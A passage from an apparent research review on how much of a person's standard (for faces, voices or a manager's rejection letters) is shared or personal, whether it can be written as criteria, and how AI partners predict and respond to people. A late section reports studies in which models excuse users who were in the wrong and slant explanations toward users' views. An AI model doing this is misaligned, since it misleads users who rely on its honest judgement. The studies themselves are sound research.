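which reaches 0.976 with about 60 people in each group. A model that reproduced the population's average perfectly would correlate at roughly √0.40, or 0.63, with a typical person. It would account for 40% of the variation in that person's ratings, even though researchers who compared it with the average would find almost nothing wrong with it.

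The other 60% is a mixture of private taste and inconsistency. To separate them, Johannes Hönekopp proposed a "beholder index" in 2006. Researchers have people rate the same faces on two occasions and divide the variation in the ratings into components. One comes from the faces, since everybody finds some more attractive than others. Another comes from combinations of person and face, when someone consistently likes a particular face more or less than the face's average and their own general generosity would predict. The index is

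b = σ²(person × face) / [σ²(face) + σ²(person × face)],

so 0 means that all stable taste is shared and 1 means that all of it is private. For persons A and B, if their answers contained no noise, the items would contribute 0.0225 and the combinations 0.01, which makes b about 0.31. A second version of the index also counts a tendency to rate everything high or low as private.

According to *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Hönekopp found that only about half of the stable variation in judgements of attractiveness was shared. Earlier research had mostly looked at average ratings and presented attractiveness as something people largely agree on. The same paper found that preferences for voices were highly personal on every measure of agreement it used. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists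 similar work on abstract art, architecture, dance and even technical writing and peer review, which is the nearest of these to judging a letter.

The personal share of a standard depends heavily on the question. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated unfamiliar faces twice. If ratings consist of a shared part, a personal part and noise, the correlation between two people's ratings reflects only the shared part, while the correlation between one person's first and second ratings reflects both parts. Dividing the first correlation by the second therefore gives roughly the shared fraction of stable judgement, and the remainder is personal.

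| Judgement | Correlation between two people | Correlation with own earlier rating | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.79 | 0.87 | 9% |
| Dominance | 0.37 | 0.62 | 40% |

The consensus alone would give a model nearly everything it needs to predict someone's judgements of gender, but would leave out much of what it needs for dominance. Coldness in a letter is probably more like dominance, since readers form both impressions without an agreed way of checking them, but nobody in this research has measured it.

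### Judgements, people and items

To separate the common part of a standard from the personal part, a test needs several people to judge the same items, each more than once. Having several people provides an average from which to measure each person's departures, and repeated judgements make it possible to distinguish a settled difference of taste from a misclick. TUX has no repeated judgements, so its data cannot be used to estimate how much of the disagreement between people is stable.

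Two rounds of judgements are enough to estimate how much of a standard is common and how much is personal. They should be far enough apart for people to forget their answers. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* used two separate sessions, and also had one group judge by their own taste and another by what they thought other people would like. A test of AI partners could use these two instructions to show whether people know when their own standard is unusual.

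Good predictions are easier to recognise when people rate the same faces more than once. The correlations for dominance imply that 37% of the variation in a single rating is shared, 25% is private and 38% is noise. Subtracting each face's average rating leaves only the private part and the noise. Even perfect predictions of a person's private taste would therefore correlate with their departures from the average at only √(0.25/0.63), or 0.63. If the person rated every face twice and researchers averaged the two ratings, the noise would halve and this limit would rise to 0.75. With four ratings, it would be 0.85.

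The number of items needed depends on whether the test is about people in general or one person. Suppose the true correlation between an agent's predicted departures from the average and people's actual departures is 0.2. With 12 items, the average number that TUX participants answered, the estimate for one person has a standard error of about 0.3, so it could easily come out negative. Averaging over 200 people would reduce the standard error to about 0.02, which is enough to show that the agent can partly predict how individuals differ from the average. The manager would need to judge about 190 items to show this for her alone, using the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the true correlation were 0.5, she would need about 30.

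Using too few people causes a similar problem. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* notes that scores for how well judges tell people apart on a single trait are unstable when the judges see only a few people, and mentions studies that used three or six.

A full map of one person's concepts usually takes too many comparisons to be practical. Studdiford and colleagues based the number of questions on a rule that n concepts in d dimensions need roughly n × d × log₂n comparisons. For 128 concepts in 30 dimensions, that is 128 × 30 × 7, or about 27,000. At three seconds each, one person would take more than 22 hours, so the human map combines answers from thousands of people. Twenty concepts in three dimensions would need only about 260 comparisons, so a small map might be practical, for example of the letters a manager has written recently.

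Researchers should also report separately how well an agent ranks people and how large it expects the differences between them to be. Cronbach illustrated this with eight candidates for interviewing jobs who had interviewed each other and predicted each other's reactions. Their differential accuracy looked fairly consistent across questions, with a reliability of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But while the size of the differences they expected between people was consistent (0.79), their ability to tell who would score higher was much less so (0.18). Cronbach acknowledged that eight people are far too few for a general conclusion, but an AI agent could give the same false impression if it always exaggerated or always played down the differences between users. He advised measuring each part separately, preferably on two independent sets of items and people.

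The choice of items can change the measured split between common and personal taste as much as the number of items can. In Hönekopp's results, the shared portion of taste varied considerably with how varied the faces were, and letters should behave the same way. If a set of drafts runs from insulting to gracious, the differences that everyone recognises might have a variance of 4 and private taste a variance of 1, which gives a beholder index of 1/5, or 0.2. If the researchers remove the drafts that nobody would send, the shared variance might fall to 1 while private taste stays the same, and the index would rise to 0.5. An assistant that already writes competent letters shows the manager only drafts that someone would send, so as it gets better at the common part of the standard, a larger share of her remaining objections will be personal.

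## Whether unstated standards can be written down

The manager could spare her assistant a lot of guessing by writing down what she wants from a letter. If she can express her standard as a list of criteria, anyone can test a model by checking its letters against the list. But if she can't put part of it into words, the list will omit that part, and a model can satisfy every item and still write letters she sends back.

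### What a list can capture

Some standards that sound vague can be written as criteria that a stranger could apply. For example, "too cold" can be replaced with "mentions something from this person's application". A set of such criteria, known as a rubric, also lets several graders score the same work and see where they disagree. A rubric can also counteract a bias towards what most people prefer, as it did for the reward model that Jia and colleagues trained to take criteria as an input.

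In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks, which were explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. GPT-4o took some requirements from prompts that developers had published, proposed others by predicting what could go wrong, and drew more from the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers kept any requirement that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, so a travel adviser might have instructions about its tone but none about warning people of bad weather. A script or a language model then checked the answers against all 20.

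The models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all now superseded. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as the weather warning, which apply only in some circumstances. Yang and colleagues suggest that many format requirements are so widely shared that developers have already trained models to meet them. If so, the 41.1% mostly measures how well a model's default behaviour matches common expectations.

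A model's habits can change without warning. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for them.

Models can become less likely to meet each requirement when the prompt states many of them. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average. If its failures were independent, only about 5% of its answers would meet all 19, compared with 78% at the higher rate. Some requirements conflicted, but Yang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the models' limited ability to follow long instructions, which may be less of a problem in newer models. They got better results from a program that selected which requirements to state, leaving out many that the model met without being told. It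 shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised accuracy by 3.8%.

Every hidden requirement in this test was already written on someone's list, like the preferences of the invented users in RealPref, so the test can't show whether that list is complete.

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems record people's goals as well as their requirements, in a lasting, editable map of what a worker is trying to achieve. Each goal comes with answers to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links it to broader goals and "how" to smaller ones. The manager might reject applicants politely because she wants them to feel that somebody took them seriously, and knowing this would help her assistant deal with a bookkeeper who has no portfolio. The worker would supply some entries.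 The system would infer others from documents, messages and actions, and treat them as provisional until the worker accepted them.

Molinaro and colleagues present no experiment with their proposal, and they concede that people are partly unaware of many of their own goals. They cite a 2008 study in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. If someone recognises an objective on reading it, the objective can evidently be put into words, even if that person could not have supplied them. But writing down a goal does not specify the standard for judging whether it has been met. For example, two managers who both want applicants to feel respected may disagree about which letters achieve this.

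### Criteria that change during grading

A list may also record what someone thought before they saw the work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool for setting up automatic grading. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

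Nine people who used language models in their jobs tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this problem "criteria drift". Even those who graded some outputs first kept refining their criteria as they graded more, and some changed earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen. Molinaro and colleagues describe a similar pattern in more recent work, in which users start without fully formed intentions and discover them while working with an AI system.

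The manager may have had a settled standard all along, and each bad letter reminds her of another part of it. In that case, her list of criteria should grow more slowly as she reads, until new letters stop adding to it. Or reading may change what she wants, so that different letters would have left her with a different list. A study of nine people using one tool can't show which is more common. One could find out by giving two groups different letters to grade, then comparing their final criteria and their verdicts on a third set. Either way, a rubric she writes before grading anything is likely to be incomplete.

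### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known argument that unstated standards can't be written down comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's handwriting, for instance, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out.

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), by the sociologist Harry Collins, discusses several kinds of tacit knowledge, including somatic and collective. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from having and using a body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. The group's norms shift too often for anyone to write a lasting rule. In an earlier book, Collins and Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter. Once everybody follows the same instructions for sounding sincere, the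 letters no longer sound sincere. Writing down the manager's standard could have the same effect. If every company's software inserted a sentence about the applicant's portfolio, that sentence would soon read like part of a form letter.

Written rules also need readers who interpret them alike. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which food-safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

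These examples make it plausible that written criteria miss something, but they don't say how much. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure it.

### Three models of the same preference

Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements in seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humour. Most of the judgements are totals of votes, follows, citations and the like, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The researchers did not ask anybody to rate anything. They used outcomes that already existed, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes a joke received, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. They divide the preference for a text X into four parts:

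P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X).

V is what a program can check, such as whether a software change makes failing tests pass. A is what people can describe in words but a program can't check, such as whether the programmer explains the reason for the change. T is whatever else people's preferences have in common, and ε is noise and personal preference.

Three models estimate these parts. The first, V, uses only the results of programs. The second, VA, adds written criteria, and a language model scores each text against them. The third, VAT, is Llama 3.1 8B trained on the texts and the human verdicts, usually with the criterion scores as well. Each model should capture everything the previous one does, because words can describe anything a program checks, and the examples contain any pattern words could summarise. The articulability gap is VAT's score minus VA's, which measures how much better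 a model trained on human verdicts predicts them than a model given only written criteria.

The gap would mean little if the criteria were poor, so the researchers searched hard for good ones. They used four existing methods. In one, a language model reads examples of winning and losing texts and proposes criteria that might separate them. In another, patterns that predict the verdicts are found inside a neural network, and a language model then describes each pattern. They also drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They turned each criterion into a program and an instruction for a judge, improved the wording automatically, and kept the criteria that best predicted the verdicts.

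### One gap, worked out

One task is to predict which stories on r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt, received many upvotes. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing scores 0.5. The programs scored 0.609, the programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792.

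The full model is 0.292 above chance. Spangher and colleagues treat this margin as the preference a model can recover from the text. The programs account for 0.109 of it, or 37.3%, and the written criteria add 0.056, or 19.2%. The remaining 0.127, or 43.5%, is the articulability gap.

The gap affects which stories a model chooses. When the criteria model and the full model picked different stories for the same prompt, readers had preferred the full model's pick about 1.5 times as often as the criteria model's. For predicting which papers attract citations, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

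The two models also ranked new stories written by language models. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model gave its top rank to a dialogue-heavy scene between a master and an apprentice. The scene had full marks on every criterion for escalation and payoff, and zero on both criteria for voice. The full model ranked a first-person account without dialogue above it. That account had full marks for voice and zero for escalation and payoff. Nobody voted on these stories, so neither choice is known to be better. Voice was on the list of criteria, so the two models differed here at least partly in how much weight they gave a criterion.

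### Which fields leave the largest gaps

The table gives the gap as a share of what the full model recovered, for 19 tasks that Spangher and colleagues examined in more detail.

| Field | Tasks | Average gap | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 3 | 39% | 36% to 42% |
| Creative writing | 2 | 39% | 34% to 44% |
| Humour | 3 | 15% | 13% to 19% |
| Software | 4 | 14% | 8% to 28% |
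| Public comments on US regulations | 2 | 14% | 12% to 15% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 12% | 5% to 26% |
| Press releases | 1 | 11% | 11% |

Fields with formal tests of correctness still have gaps, because people don't reward correctness alone. Programs that checked whether mathematical answers were right barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept. Criteria such as a brief, clear argument predicted this better. Creative writing varies more than the table suggests. The full model did no better than the written criteria on a list of the year's best very short stories, which is not among the 19 tasks.

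The paper seems to contradict itself about humour. Its introduction groups humour with creative writing and peer review, as fields where people can articulate only 61–85% of the shared preference, but also calls it "highly articulable". Both descriptions probably come from humour's median articulable share of 85%, which is the top of that group's range and the bottom of the range for software, mathematics, journalism and law. The scores in the paper's appendix give shares of 68%, 81%, 85%, 88% and 96% for the five humour tasks that have a full model. Humour therefore resembles those four fields more than it resembles fiction. It stands out because programs can check so little of it, with a median of 30%.

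One of the best criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability". A judge can apply this written criterion only by already knowing what people like to share. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. The manager could write "not cold" at the top of her rubric, but an assistant would score well with it only if it already understood her.

### Criteria that the search missed

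A sceptic may suspect that there were better criteria to find. Spangher and colleagues estimate the value of the missing ones with capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not caught. If most of the criteria in the latest round of searching have turned up before, few probably remain. The limit on what the rest could add is

G × μ / (1 − μ),

where G is how much the last round improved the score and μ is the share of its proposals that were new. Suppose the last round proposed 100 criteria, 40 of them new, and raised the score by 0.006. The missing criteria could then add at most 0.006 × 0.4/0.6, or 0.004.

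The formula assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested the formula by stopping seven of their searches early, at a total of 30 points, and the later gains always stayed within the limit. The full inequality has a term for rare but valuable criteria that violate this assumption, but the limits in the table don't include it.

| Task | Written criteria | Full model | Gap | Limit on missing criteria |
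|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that news outlets picked up | 0.749 | 0.774 | 0.025 | 0.130 |
| A comedy show's favourite tweets | 0.703 | 0.732 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Papers that a conference highlighted | 0.589 | 0.639 | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Public comments that an agency answered | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Joke upvotes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
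| Solutions matching a competition's official approach | 0.772 | 0.785 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

In the first four tasks, the limit is larger than the gap, so criteria that nobody has found yet could explain the whole gap. The limit is probably too high for the BBC articles, where the last rounds of searching added almost nothing. For story upvotes, the criteria seemed to be levelling off at about 0.668, far below the full model's 0.792. Only ten of the tasks have such a limit. Searching can raise the score of the written criteria a lot, as it did for the comedy show's tweets, from 0.529 to 0.703.

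Better prompt wording and judges helped less. Spangher and colleagues estimate that perfecting the prompts would add at most 0.05 to a task's score, and an ideal judge at most 0.031. Together, these gains would not close the 0.127 gap for stories, though they could close most of the smaller gaps. Combining the criteria in more complicated ways made no difference.

None of the criteria came from a rubric written by an expert for the study, and a good editor might know something the search missed. But the search also found criteria that people might never have stated. A preference is "articulable" here if any person or program can put it into words, which is a much weaker requirement than the manager being able to do so herself.

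### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model might also have an unfair advantage if it relies on cues unrelated to writing quality. For example, if horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more upvotes, a model can learn to favour the first person without learning anything about good writing. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues, removed some from the data, and then subtracted from the full model's scores whatever the remaining cues could predict.

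For stories, subtracting 70 cues lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737. The written criteria scored 0.665, so the full model's lead shrank from 0.127 to 0.072, which is about 30% of what the full model still recovers. In ten of the 13 tasks with this analysis, the full model's score fell to or below that of the written criteria.

The researchers consider those ten results uninformative, because the subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a cue. Longer stories, for example, may get more votes because of their length, their quality or both, and the method removes both effects. Random cues unrelated to the texts also lowered the scores somewhat. The objection is fair, but the gap clearly remains under the strictest test in only three tasks: story upvotes, citations, and whether an agency agreed with a public comment. The margin in the last task is tiny. The evidence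 that written criteria miss something is therefore good for popular fiction and citations, but much weaker for most of the other tasks.

For citations, part of what is missing may be knowledge of other papers. The researchers gave the criteria model the outcomes of the most similar papers in its training data, without adding any criteria. This raised its score from 0.627 to 0.746, closing 46% of the gap. A paper's success depends on what else researchers have published, which a description of that paper alone can't include. A reader who doesn't know the field can't apply a criterion like "novel", even though it is easy to write down. The same method did not improve results for jokes.

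### More judges, larger gaps

Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Expert selections, such as prizes, had the smallest gaps, and community votes had the largest. Within peer review, written criteria accounted for 64% of what the full model could predict about which papers a conference would highlight, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations.

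Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but their appendix shows that the support is weak. In the community tasks, the number of judges is often the outcome itself, since a story with more upvotes has had more people vote for it. Across the other tasks, the number of judges mostly reflects the type of judgement. One person accepts an answer, a few reviewers assess a paper and a crowd votes on a joke. Experts who choose prizewinners may also have to defend their choices, which would favour reasons they can state. The researchers say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it.

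### From a community's standard to one person's

The equation puts personal preference and noise in the same term, so it would count a manager's unusual taste in letters as an error. The 43.5% gap for a forum's readers is therefore not an estimate of how much of their standards any one reader would be unable to write down.

If a full model predicts verdicts better than a list of criteria does, the gap could be mistaken for tacit knowledge even when the managers have none. Suppose half of all managers send back any letter without a personal remark, and the other half send back any letter that has one. Each manager's rule fits into one sentence, but personal remarks make no difference in their combined verdicts, so a single list of criteria can't predict them. If the letters also show which company sent them, a full model can learn each manager's rule and predict every verdict.

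Something similar happened with posts that moderators had removed from four online communities. With one set of weights for all four, the written criteria scored 0.606 and the full model 0.889. The same criteria scored 0.837 when the researchers fitted them to the community r/books alone. Spangher and colleagues conclude that part of the apparent gap came from disagreement between communities about which criteria matter. In eight other tasks, including story upvotes, splitting the data into subfields made little difference. The researchers could not split the data by individual person, because most of it doesn't record who cast which vote.

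To find out how much of the manager's own standard fits into words, researchers could have her judge a set of letters and then predict her verdicts on new ones in three ways:

- from a list of criteria that she writes herself;
- from a list that a program derives from her verdicts;
- from her earlier letters and verdicts, with no list at all.

If her earlier verdicts predict her later ones better than her own list of criteria does, but no better than the program's list, her standard can be written down, even though she couldn't do it herself. If they predict better than both lists, part of her standard may be impossible to put into words, or the program may have missed a criterion.

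Suppose predictions from her earlier verdicts are right 75% of the time, predictions from a list are right 70% of the time, and the two differ on a quarter of the letters. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in accuracy at the usual 5% threshold, she would have to judge nearly 800 new letters. Researchers could reduce this to about 200 by showing her only the letters on which the predictions differ. Judging even 200 letters may change her criteria, so she would need to judge some of the early ones again at the end.

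## Whether alignment on a test shows in the collaboration

For collaboration, a test of silent agreement matters only if it predicts how a partner will behave or how well the work will go. Suppose the manager and her assistant judge 200 letters separately and agree on nearly all of them, but when she asks it for a new letter, it writes one she finds cold. The assistant applied her standard when it judged letters but not when it wrote one, so the agreement was of little use to her. Li and colleagues argue that much collaboration depends on tacit understanding. A critic can reply that a model may share a person's judgements without acting on them or understanding the person, and that a partner with different standards may be more useful.

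### Models that register a wish and ignore it

People who share something they made may want recognition or an evaluation. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models detect the difference and whether their replies reflect it. Each test message ended with a standard line, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence showed what the sender wanted. In one version, the sender was proud of the birdhouse and didn't usually share such things. In another, the sender asked for blunt criticism.

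A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the message "recognition" if the total is above a threshold and "evaluation" if it is below. Kwon fitted the weights on messages with seven pairs of wordings and tested them on messages with an eighth pair, so the probe could not succeed by learning particular phrases. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24 out of 36. A program that only counted words was right 48% of the time, which is about chance.

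The probe also reached 100% in five other models, for a total of six models from four families. The table shows how often each model's replies to people who wanted recognition contained no offer of feedback.

| Model | Ordinary replies | Replies with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
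| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The top three models contained the information about the sender's wish, but more than a third of their replies offered feedback anyway. Kwon steered a model towards "recognition" by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the numbers at one layer while the model wrote. In Qwen2.5-3B, this worked about as well as an instruction that spelled out the sender's wish (93%). A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for made the replies worse (45%).

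A probe shows only that an outside program can find the information, which may not affect the model's replies. Steering is stronger evidence, especially because none of 48 random pushes of the same size had as large an effect in either of the two models that Kwon checked. But the same push also reduced criticism when senders had asked for it. The share of replies that offered criticism fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in the Llama model. Kwon argues that the push is more than a switch for feedback, because it has little in common with a direction fitted to the replies alone, but this distinction would matter little to someone who asked for criticism and received congratulations.

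The three models that often ignored the wish have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better, at 78%. Kwon also wrote the messages, and for four of the six models used the same messages to choose the layer for steering and to measure the effect of steering. Steering did no better than random pushes on a different contrast, between wanting support and wanting help.

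Even in the main test, senders come close to stating what they want. When they only implied it, by calling the object a birthday present for their mother or part of a portfolio, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time, though counting words was right 65%. A choice between praise and criticism is also much simpler than the manager's idea of coldness. A probe could detect that coldness only if she had labelled many letters.

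### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, makes a similar distinction. Riemer and colleagues use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict what another agent will do, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to respond well to it. They measure the literal kind by how far the predictions differ from the partner's actual moves. For the functional kind they use regret,

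Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the reward the model earns in round t and r*ₜ is what the best possible response to this particular partner would have earned.

Suppose the partner in rock, paper, scissors plays rock 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who always answers with paper scores 100. A model that predicts rock every time but divides its own moves evenly among the three options wins about as often as it loses, so it scores about 0. Its regret is therefore about 100, or 1 per round.

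Several older open models behaved much like this. LLaMA-2 70B predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves, but its regret was 0.97 per round. Playing the best response to its own predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05. A simple learning program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.08. LLaMA-3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when the researchers told it what its partner was about to play.

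A more recent model in the same study reversed the pattern. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a regret of just 0.07 against partners that always made the same move, although it predicted only 64% of their moves. Against partners that reacted to its own play, its regret rose to 0.91. This model would have ranked below LLaMA-2 70B on a test of prediction, even though LLaMA-2 70B was a much worse partner in the simple game.

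Riemer and colleagues also apply the distinction to Wavelength. A player may know exactly what a partner associates with "fresh coffee" and still misplace the dial, because the partner keeps the ends of the scale for extreme cases. To score well, the player has to account for both the partner's associations and how the partner uses the dial.

The best evidence for newer models comes from *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which puts teams of agents in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, such as which rooms it can enter, and can send only a few messages. To succeed, the agents have to work out what their partners don't know and tell them. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another agent believes. They rejected any task that agents could not complete when every agent had all the information, so failures should mostly come from poor coordination. The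 table gives average scores for four of the seven models.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts. But a program wrote the hard tasks from examples that current models, including GPT-5.4, had mostly failed, so the low completion rates partly reflect how the researchers built the set. They did not select tasks for difficult belief questions in the same way. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models had higher task completion rates than belief-question accuracy, though the percentages aren't directly comparable because completing a task takes many steps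 and answering a question takes one. Predicting and acting are still separate abilities in these models, but acting isn't always the weaker one.

*ToMAS* (2026) points out that the evidence for this gap comes from abstract games, isolated questions and simulated households. In all of these, a program can check whether the agent did the right thing, but only the manager can judge whether a letter feels cold.

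### Feeling understood

People seem to feel more connected to those who share their perspective. In *Learning to communicate a shared wavelength*, Mahaphanit and colleagues had one player give three clues to a hidden target on a spectrum such as painful to pleasant. The guesser chose a position after each clue, and the clue giver separately predicted that choice. Guessers felt more connected to clue givers who predicted their choices accurately, and to those whose clues they would have given themselves.

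An accurate prediction suggests that the clue giver knows how the guesser thinks, while a clue that the guesser would also have chosen suggests that they think alike. Knowing how someone thinks and thinking like them therefore both seem to matter for connection, though the experiment doesn't show that either one causes it. For example, a guesser who already likes the clue giver may be readier to say "I would have given that clue too". An easy clue might also make predictions more accurate and the game more enjoyable.

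The result fits the theory of shared reality, in which people want others to share their feelings as well as their view of the facts. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 review for this idea, Elisa Baek and Carolyn Parkinson's *Shared understanding and social connection*, which brings together social psychology, neuroscience and the study of social networks.

This research is some evidence that people will enjoy working with an assistant that sees things their way, and weaker evidence that they will do better work with one. The players in the Wavelength experiment were also all human, and people may not feel understood by a program even if it predicts them as well as a human partner does.

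### Agreement that requires no understanding

An assistant can also make a user feel understood by agreeing with whatever they say. Researchers call this and similar habits "sycophancy". *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which flatters or excuses the user, from perspective sycophancy, which presents a subject too much from the user's point of view.

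In their study, 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it 90 messages on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the replies and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

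Without any earlier conversation, 30% to 73% of the replies were sycophantic, depending on the model. Adding a profile of the student, drawn from the two weeks of messages, raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. But Llama 4 Scout's rate rose by 15 points when the researchers gave it conversations that contained nothing about the student. The researchers also checked two models for a link between how well they described a student's personality and how often they excused the student, and found no significant one. Models can therefore agree more with a user without understanding the user any better.

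To test perspective sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on political topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversations. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own views. On average, including the conversations made no significant difference. But the explanations came closer to a student's views when the model inferred the student's politics more accurately. For each step up a five-step accuracy scale, the ratings rose by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT.

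But the students supplied both ratings. A student who rates everything generously will call the model's description of their politics accurate and also find its explanations close to their views. The analysis doesn't fully correct for this, because it takes accuracy into account only for explanations written with the conversations. The researchers could correct for it by subtracting each student's rating of the explanation written without the conversations.

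One could test whether an assistant understands the manager's standard or merely agrees with her by showing it the same letter in two separate conversations. In one she says she finds the letter cold, and in the other she says she finds it warm. An assistant that has grasped her standard should question one of these statements. If it agrees with both, it is echoing her. TUX avoids mistaking agreement for understanding by never showing its agents the person's answers.

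Perspective sycophancy is harder to separate from understanding because it seems to depend on understanding. The assistant should adopt the manager's perspective when she wants a letter in her own style, but when she wants to know whether an applicant will find the letter hurtful, she needs a judgement that doesn't simply follow hers. Likewise, in Kwon's test, congratulating the sender on the birdhouse was right because the sender wanted recognition. If the sender had asked whether the birdhouse was any good, and it wasn't, congratulations would have been sycophantic.

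### When a different standard helps

An assistant that judges exactly as the manager does can't catch her mistakes. Suppose she wrongly predicts how applicants will react to 20 out of 100 letters. An assistant with her standard gets the same 20 wrong, so it never gives her a reason to look at them again. A different assistant gets 25 wrong, but only 5 of these are among her 20. It disagrees with her about 35 letters. She is wrong about 15 of those, and the assistant is wrong about the other 20.

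If she looks again at those 35 and decides correctly 80% of the time, she makes 7 mistakes among them. Adding the 5 letters that both got wrong gives 12 mistakes instead of 20, so the assistant helps her even though it is less accurate than she is. She has to be right 57% of the time on her second look to do as well as she would alone. If she is right only half the time, she ends up with about 22 mistakes.

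The example assumes that the applicants' reactions determine who is right. When the work only has to please the manager, as with the wording of her own speech, an assistant with different standards will mostly write drafts that she sends back. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes a system for both situations. It trains one model to match human judgement, which builds trust but can reinforce poor decisions, and another to make up for people's weaknesses. A rule determines which model to use in each case.

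*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) comes closest to showing how the fit between a person and an AI system affects their work. Ju and Aral randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents instructed to show a high or low level of each Big Five trait. Each pair had 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank, using a chat window and a shared workspace. The pairs made 7,266 advertisements, which 1,168 other people rated.

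Similarity of personality is a poor general rule for choosing a partner. Extraverted people produced better text with an extraverted agent, and conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious one. But conscientious people also did better with an agent high in openness, and people high in openness wrote better text with a conscientious agent. The worst combination was an extraverted person with a conscientious agent, which lowered quality by 0.39 standard deviations, followed by conscientious people with agreeable agents (0.29) and neurotic people with conscientious agents (0.26).

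In these three combinations, the agent questioned its partner slightly less, and took direction slightly more, than an agent with a low level of the same trait. Ju and Aral suggest this may partly explain the lower quality. Their explanation fits the idea that a useful partner sometimes resists, but it is still a guess because they did not vary how much the agents pushed back.

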